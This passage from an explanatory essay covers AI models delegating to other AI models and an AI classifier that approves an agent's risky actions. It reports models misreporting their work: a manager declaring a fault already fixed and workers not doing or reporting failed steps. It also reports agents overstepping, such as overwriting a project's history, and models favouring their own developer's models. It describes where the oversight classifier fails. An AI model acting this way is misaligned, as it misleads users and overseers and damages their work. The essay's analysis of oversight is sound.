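Liu estimates that directing took about a fifth as much text from the expensive model as doing the whole job. Most of the benefit came from telling the worker what to investigate and change, since review alone added little. A weak manager didn't seem to help. On a smaller set, GPT-5-mini succeeded at 42% of repairs when directed by another copy of itself and 44% alone, although the pair processed about five times as much text. Liu concludes that a weak manager does harm, but a difference of one repair in 50 is weak evidence for that.

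Liu attributes this to developers training models to do whole jobs alone. A coding model learns to read files, edit code and run tests in one continuous session, so it gets little practice at giving instructions or keeping to someone else's. When Liu let the manager see the files, it tended to declare the fault already fixed instead of sending a worker to look. Workers given vague instructions sometimes described what they would do but didn't do it. The explanation is plausible, but the trial of file access covered only five repairs, and Liu did not test whether training a model to delegate would improve its performance. Liu's program also set the roles and the order of the work, so Sonnet never chose who did what.

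*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of 11 models pass part of a task to any of the others. When the models knew only the others' names, they picked the one with the best record at that kind of work 14% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected from random choice. When they could look up the records, they picked it 30% of the time. Their results on the tasks did not improve, probably because they delegated so rarely. Some models also favoured others from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though it delegated only 52 times in that comparison.

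The handover can also lose information. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about facts too recent for them to have learned in training. The models answered 75% correctly on average when they searched the web themselves, but 66% when they acted as managers and had to send each question to a worker, another copy of the same model. One manager asked for the release year of the book *The Calamity Club* but told the worker it was a film. Another received the right publication year but rejected it in favour of a wrong one from memory. Workers sometimes failed to open a web page and didn't report it, so the manager sent them back to the same page.

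Models seem to be worse at combining results than at assigning work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three managerial skills: dividing tasks, choosing workers and combining the results. They were weakest at combining the results. The models did better when they had notes from earlier runs, including descriptions of each worker's strengths, much as the analyst would do better with her own records.

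Developers have started to train models for these roles, so the weakness may not last. *SearchSwarm* (2026) trains a model to decide when to delegate and what the worker needs to know. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) trains one to answer simple questions itself and divide up only the complicated ones. The review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that nobody has yet shown that a trained system can choose well among the hundreds of agents that the largest commercial systems use.

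### Approving an agent's actions

AI systems have already taken over one supervisory decision, whether to let an agent take its next step. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in several Claude Code plans. An AI classifier now reviews risky actions in place of the user, who approved 97% of them. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, the company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

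Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company used. The evidence comes from the company that sells the product, although outside firms ran some of the tests. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes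 changes themselves.

These results concern single actions. A classifier can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should have been given the job or whether a colleague would have done it better. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and only 3% of its permission requests, so they seem to pay more attention to that kind of question. Some of the plan rejections may just be requests for changes, but they suggest that people still have something to add when choosing an approach.

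### Goals, risk and responsibility

Even a system that routed every task perfectly would need a goal. If it minimised working time, it would take the legal summary away from the analyst, even if she enjoyed writing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to assign work to people, and that research links such systems to stress and worse jobs. An agent that hands back whatever it can't do is also assigning work, and the analyst could end up with only those tasks.

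Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A system could use past results to estimate its chance of success and the time needed for checking. The damage from a failure, D in the earlier formula, is harder to estimate because it depends on what the company cares about. An email that annoys a client might matter little to one firm but lose another firm its main customer.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents, separates responsibility for an agent from the agent's permission to act. The owner answers for the agent and grants it authority for a limited time. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. After that authority expires, she is still accountable for what the agent did with it.

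People can delegate much of this too. An agent can work out many of the analyst's goals from her past reports and ask about the rest. Auto mode comes with more than twenty default rules about what to block, and anyone who leaves them unchanged has let Anthropic set most of their limits. Most people will probably accept sensible defaults. A company can also pay an insurer or a supplier to bear the cost of mistakes. But insurers and suppliers are people or companies with something to lose, so responsibility moves to them, not to the AI.

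Choosing to rely on such a system is itself a decision about what to delegate. The analyst would no longer need to know whether the agent was better at wage tables or legal summaries, but she would need to know whether its forecasts were accurate. She could check whether about 80% of the tasks it rated at 80% succeeded, and give it a few tasks that it should hand back. That is much less to learn than the strengths of every model, but misjudging the router could do more harm, because a bad one would misdirect all her work, not just one task.
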